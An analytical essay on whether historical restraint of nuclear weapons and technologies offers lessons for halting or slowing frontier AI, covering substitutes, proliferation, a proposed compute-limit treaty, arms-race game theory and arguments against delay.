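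Proposals for controlling AI often take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. But most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also explain why copying the agency might fail. Software is much harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do most of the research, and governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), more than 60 specialists who met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss the comparison also doubted that anybody could create an AI equivalent of the whole system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

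Hatz thinks the analogy is useful anyway, partly as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Countries that trail in AI could likewise reject a limit that kept them behind. Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of even Los Alamos, and infers that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will give them time for it at the end.

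A warning drawn from one technology can be useful for another even when the two have little in common. AI and weapons would need to be much more alike to justify the hope that people can hold back AI because they once held back certain weapons.

### The most useful weapons went ahead

A technology is easy to give up when something else does the job nearly as well for about the same price. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this point about nuclear power in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that countries could restrict it because they had coal, oil, gas and dams. They think the real test of whether a technology can be held back is one with no substitute, such as the atomic bomb, which several countries built and went on stockpiling. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

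The seven nuclear projects fit this pattern well, because most of them had a good substitute. The hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile, which had no good substitute, went into service in large numbers.

Rough estimates for the individual projects support the same conclusion. The estimated chance that concern about harm stopped deployment is about 70 percent for the neutron bomb, 25 percent for the nuclear gas wells, and under 10 percent each for the aircraft, Pluto and Orion. If the gigaton bomb and radiological weapons count as zero, the expected total is a little over one project out of seven. Using Project Chariot instead of the gas wells to represent Plowshare would hardly change that total.

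Barnett and colleagues add cases in which governments tried to hold back something useful and failed. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but within five years its controls had collapsed as the software spread over the internet. Encryption software resembles an AI model more closely than a bomber does, since anyone with a copy can make another. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning appears to be an exception, but argue that it would take decades to give any country an advantage.

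Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that nobody could refute the claim that decisively useful technologies always arrive, because anyone defending it can call a technology decisively useful if it arrives and deny that it was if it doesn't. The objection is fair when people judge usefulness afterwards. But a military requirement or a company's offer to pay is evidence of usefulness from before the decision to deploy. By that standard the neutron bomb is a small counterexample, because the Pentagon asked for it and fear in Europe probably kept it from being deployed there.

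Other counterexamples come from outside nuclear technology. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Geneticists organised a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, then accepted lasting rules. Hardly anyone tries to alter the genes of human babies, and someone who did so in China went to prison. Grace offers the list as guesses, and many of the technologies on it were only delayed. Even so, they are probably better evidence that such worries can hold back something people badly want than most of the seven nuclear projects are.

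### Why only nine countries have the bomb

The best reply to Barnett and colleagues is the history of the atomic bomb itself. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that this warning drew on a secret study by McNamara, which listed eight countries that might get the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only four of them built one, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

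Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and about two dozen others retain some of the ability to make them. So most of the governments that could have built the most powerful weapon in history chose not to, and almost all of them have stuck to that choice.

Countries' reasons for doing without the bomb matter for the comparison with AI. Some had a substitute, because the United States or the Soviet Union had promised to protect them. Others had reason to fear sanctions or attack. Israel, for example, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A government that gives up the bomb for these reasons is acting in its own interest, which isn't restraint in the sense used for the other cases.

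Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, closely tied to horror at what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, may have been more important than guarantees, export controls and threats. Following such a norm is closer to restraint than responding to those other influences, but its effect is hard to measure separately, because a country with a powerful ally and the threat of sanctions already has other reasons not to build the bomb.

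The history of the bomb's spread is good evidence that governments can limit a uniquely useful weapon, but weaker evidence that concern for others is what limits it. This difference may not matter much for AI, because if inspections and sanctions kept a dangerous system from being built, they would protect people as well as a developer's conscience would.

Less encouragingly, the limits took three decades to become strong, and strengthening them required shocks such as India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. They also did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

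### Conditions that AI mostly lacks

Maas, who is hopeful about restraint in general, lists features that seem to have helped in earlier cases: a long development time, an uncertain payoff, no profitable use in the meantime, and either control by a single institution or public dislike. Maas grants that these features are absent or weaker in AI, and concludes that the history should make people less pessimistic, but not very optimistic.

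Most of the nuclear projects match that description. Pluto earned nothing before it was cancelled, and McNamara could end it by not requesting it. But an AI company can sell each model and use it to develop the next, and no single official can stop every developer.

Rick Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, adds that outsiders can tell fairly early when somebody is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Limits on deployment may also slow AI development less than Korzekwa thinks they slowed the development of nuclear power, because developers can learn a great deal from models they use only inside the company.

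| | The seven nuclear projects | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Good ones for most: ballistic missiles, smaller bombs, ordinary digging and drilling | Good ones for any single model; none for AI that could do most human work |
| Number of developers | One government in the United States, and sometimes a Soviet counterpart | Several companies, most of them in the United States and China |
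| Profit along the way | Almost none | Sales of every released model, and faster research from unreleased ones |
| Visibility of tests | High for explosions, which leave traces abroad; lower for ground tests | Large data centres are easy to find, but what they are computing is not |
| Who can veto | The president, the defence secretary and committees of Congress; voters in Colorado | Each company's leaders, for their own models; governments, within their own borders |
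| Who bears the harm | Mainly people near test sites, under flight paths or in the target area | Possibly everyone, including the developers |

Two rows of the table offer some hope. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which makes the data centres visible. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) explains that a small number of factories make virtually all of the best chips, with machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

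Four of the institute's researchers have drafted a treaty that relies on this concentration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI that is much smarter than people at everything. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than some well-known models of 2025 had used. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need its approval. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

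The comparison between chips and uranium has limits. The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda explains why in a paper that the Federation of American Scientists published with its account of the Washington meeting. He argues that the IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium largely from physics, but nobody can do the same for chips, because the danger also depends on data, training methods and the design of the system.

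Researchers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the slowest of those rates, a model that now takes 100,000 H100s to train would, after eight years, need

*100,000 ÷ 3⁸ ≈ 15 chips*

which is just under the treaty's limit of 16. At the fastest rate it would get there in little more than two years. This assumes that training takes as long as before. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They think it could work because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills.

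Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so he recommends acting early.

Drago thinks people can create the missing substitutes, and cites renewable energy. For a long time it couldn't compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported it until it could. He wants the same support for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. The example is a good one, but renewable energy needed decades of subsidy, and Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue that AI that still needs a human worker will always lose to AI that doesn't.

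Public aversion can grow too, especially after an accident. Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, though he isn't sure how much such disasters create opposition rather than just give existing opponents an example. Panda warns that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because it may improve and spread gradually, as electricity did. The attack on Hugging Face changed Amodei's view of the danger, but nobody died in it.

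Norms among scientists can hold back a technology before any disaster happens, but they can also break quickly. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Two years later the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Such a taboo would be harder to establish among AI researchers, since many have already built careers on the work.

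### Whether it pays to race

Grace argues that AI developers may face quite different incentives from those in an arms race, because AI might destroy its maker. On this view, people treat AI as an arms race when they raise the common worry that a developer that stops may lose to one that doesn't.

In her version of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that has more weapons than the other takes the other's 10 units. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both sides lose everything. One side's average result is:

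| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

The −1 combines an even chance of winning or losing 10 with the cost of building:

*0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −1*

In this game, each side does best by copying the other. Both prefer that neither builds, so an agreement could last if each side could see that the other was keeping to it.

The result depends on how likely disaster is. If *p* is the chance of disaster, building alone brings on average

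*10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 1 = 9 − 20p*

which is a gain whenever *p* is below 45 percent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. With that figure, Grace's numbers produce an ordinary arms race again.

But Grace made the numbers up, and she points out that the harm from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building advanced AI. If a disaster takes 100 units from each side instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below about 8 percent (9 ÷ 110). A government that believed the 10 percent figure would then hold back if its rival did too.

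In this game, a second builder adds nothing to the danger, so once the rival is building, joining in is still the better choice unless disaster is more than 90 percent likely. This holds however bad the disaster would be. Grace's argument therefore supports an agreement that both sides can check more strongly than it supports one side stopping alone.

Grace does have a model in which one side can benefit from holding back alone. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Even if AI built without safety work has only a 7 percent chance of killing everyone, and the rival puts all its effort into speed, a side's best choice can be to put all its effort into safety. Doing so gives up the race but makes the likely winner's AI much safer. Grace doesn't put much trust in this model either, because small changes in the assumptions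 change the answer.

Developers may also disagree about the odds of disaster. One who thinks it very unlikely will see an ordinary race, and one such developer is enough to start it. In Time, Grace adds that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal about which company wins, even if the rest of the world has little reason to. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person might run for fear that somebody else will.

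### When one system is enough for disaster

With most earlier technologies, the danger grew with the number of machines. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will probably think two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that stops most stations from being built prevents most of the harm. Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, norms and rules as strong as those that held back nuclear power would not be enough.

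Suppose that 20 groups are able to build a dangerous machine and that restraint has a 95 percent chance of stopping each of them, independently of the others. On average only one of the 20 gets built. If the machine is a power station, restraint has prevented 95 percent of the harm. But the chance that at least one group goes ahead is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent*

so if one machine is enough for a disaster, restraint has probably failed. By this standard the limits on the spread of the bomb, which left nine countries with nuclear weapons, would count as a failure too.

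The groups wouldn't really act independently, since a strong treaty might stop nearly all of them at once. But the treaty would have to cover every country with the means to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control such systems.

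Some nuclear technologies went undeployed for a long time, but those that went undeployed longest were mainly ones that few people wanted. When someone did want a weapon and concern about harm delayed it, the delay could be short. For example, the United States began producing neutron bombs about three years after President Carter deferred them.

An AI treaty might also be easy to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements. Their terms for ending mainly cover how a country can leave early, and none specifies when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. For an AI treaty, Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. A country that left might be training a frontier model again within months, whereas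 Russia needed about 24 years to get from starting work on its nuclear-powered missile to a long flight.

Destroying a finished model is not a secure way to hold it back, because copies could survive. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Peter Barnett concludes that a government could delete a dangerous model completely and still be unable to prove it to a rival. If so, limits have to apply before training, when it is hardest to know how dangerous the model will be.

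Grace partly answers these objections by arguing that a few extra years would help if researchers used them to make AI safer. She thinks people who worry about AI tend to assume that a temporary delay is worthless, which she calls a bad mental habit. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they fear it wouldn't be enough. The record of short delays is thus more relevant to a plan that needs a few years than to one that needs decades.

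### The case against holding AI back

Some people would oppose holding AI back even if it were possible. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize want to speed up full automation because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that could add many years to the lives of billions of people.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

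A much simpler sum than Bostrom's shows what this reasoning implies about delay. About 0.8 percent of the people alive today will die within a year. Suppose superintelligence would either save everyone who lived to see it or kill them all, and that the chance of its killing them is now 10 percent. For people alive today, waiting a year is worth it if

*0.992 × (1 − risk after the wait) > 0.90*

which means that the wait must cut the risk from 10 percent to below about 9.3 percent. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly. If he is right, even this calculation favours a short delay. A halt of several decades looks much worse, because a large share of the people now alive would die before it ended. But the sum ignores future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out.

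Bostrom apparently accepts that limitation. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who seems to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue this is the correct moral stance, only that it may be part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

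Other opponents worry more about rivals. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a pause of that length by the United States alone could use up all of it. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would also give up the lead and that inspections might expose secrets, but they still prefer it to a race. In the earlier *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher rated an American government project to build superintelligence first as a high risk for loss of control, war and lasting tyranny. Both work at MIRI, so their verdict is not surprising, but opponents of a halt still need to address the danger that the winner of the race can't control what it has built.

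Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison depends on their forecast, because if superintelligence turns out to be distant, people would have accepted the surveillance for very little benefit.

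Peter Barnett suggests the less demanding step of preparing for a halt without starting one. Governments would record where the chips are, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, and require companies to report dangerous AI abilities. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake today could still support these preparations in case one is needed later. But people who fear government control of computing would object even to the preparations, and companies that want to sell chips widely would have to give up some customers.
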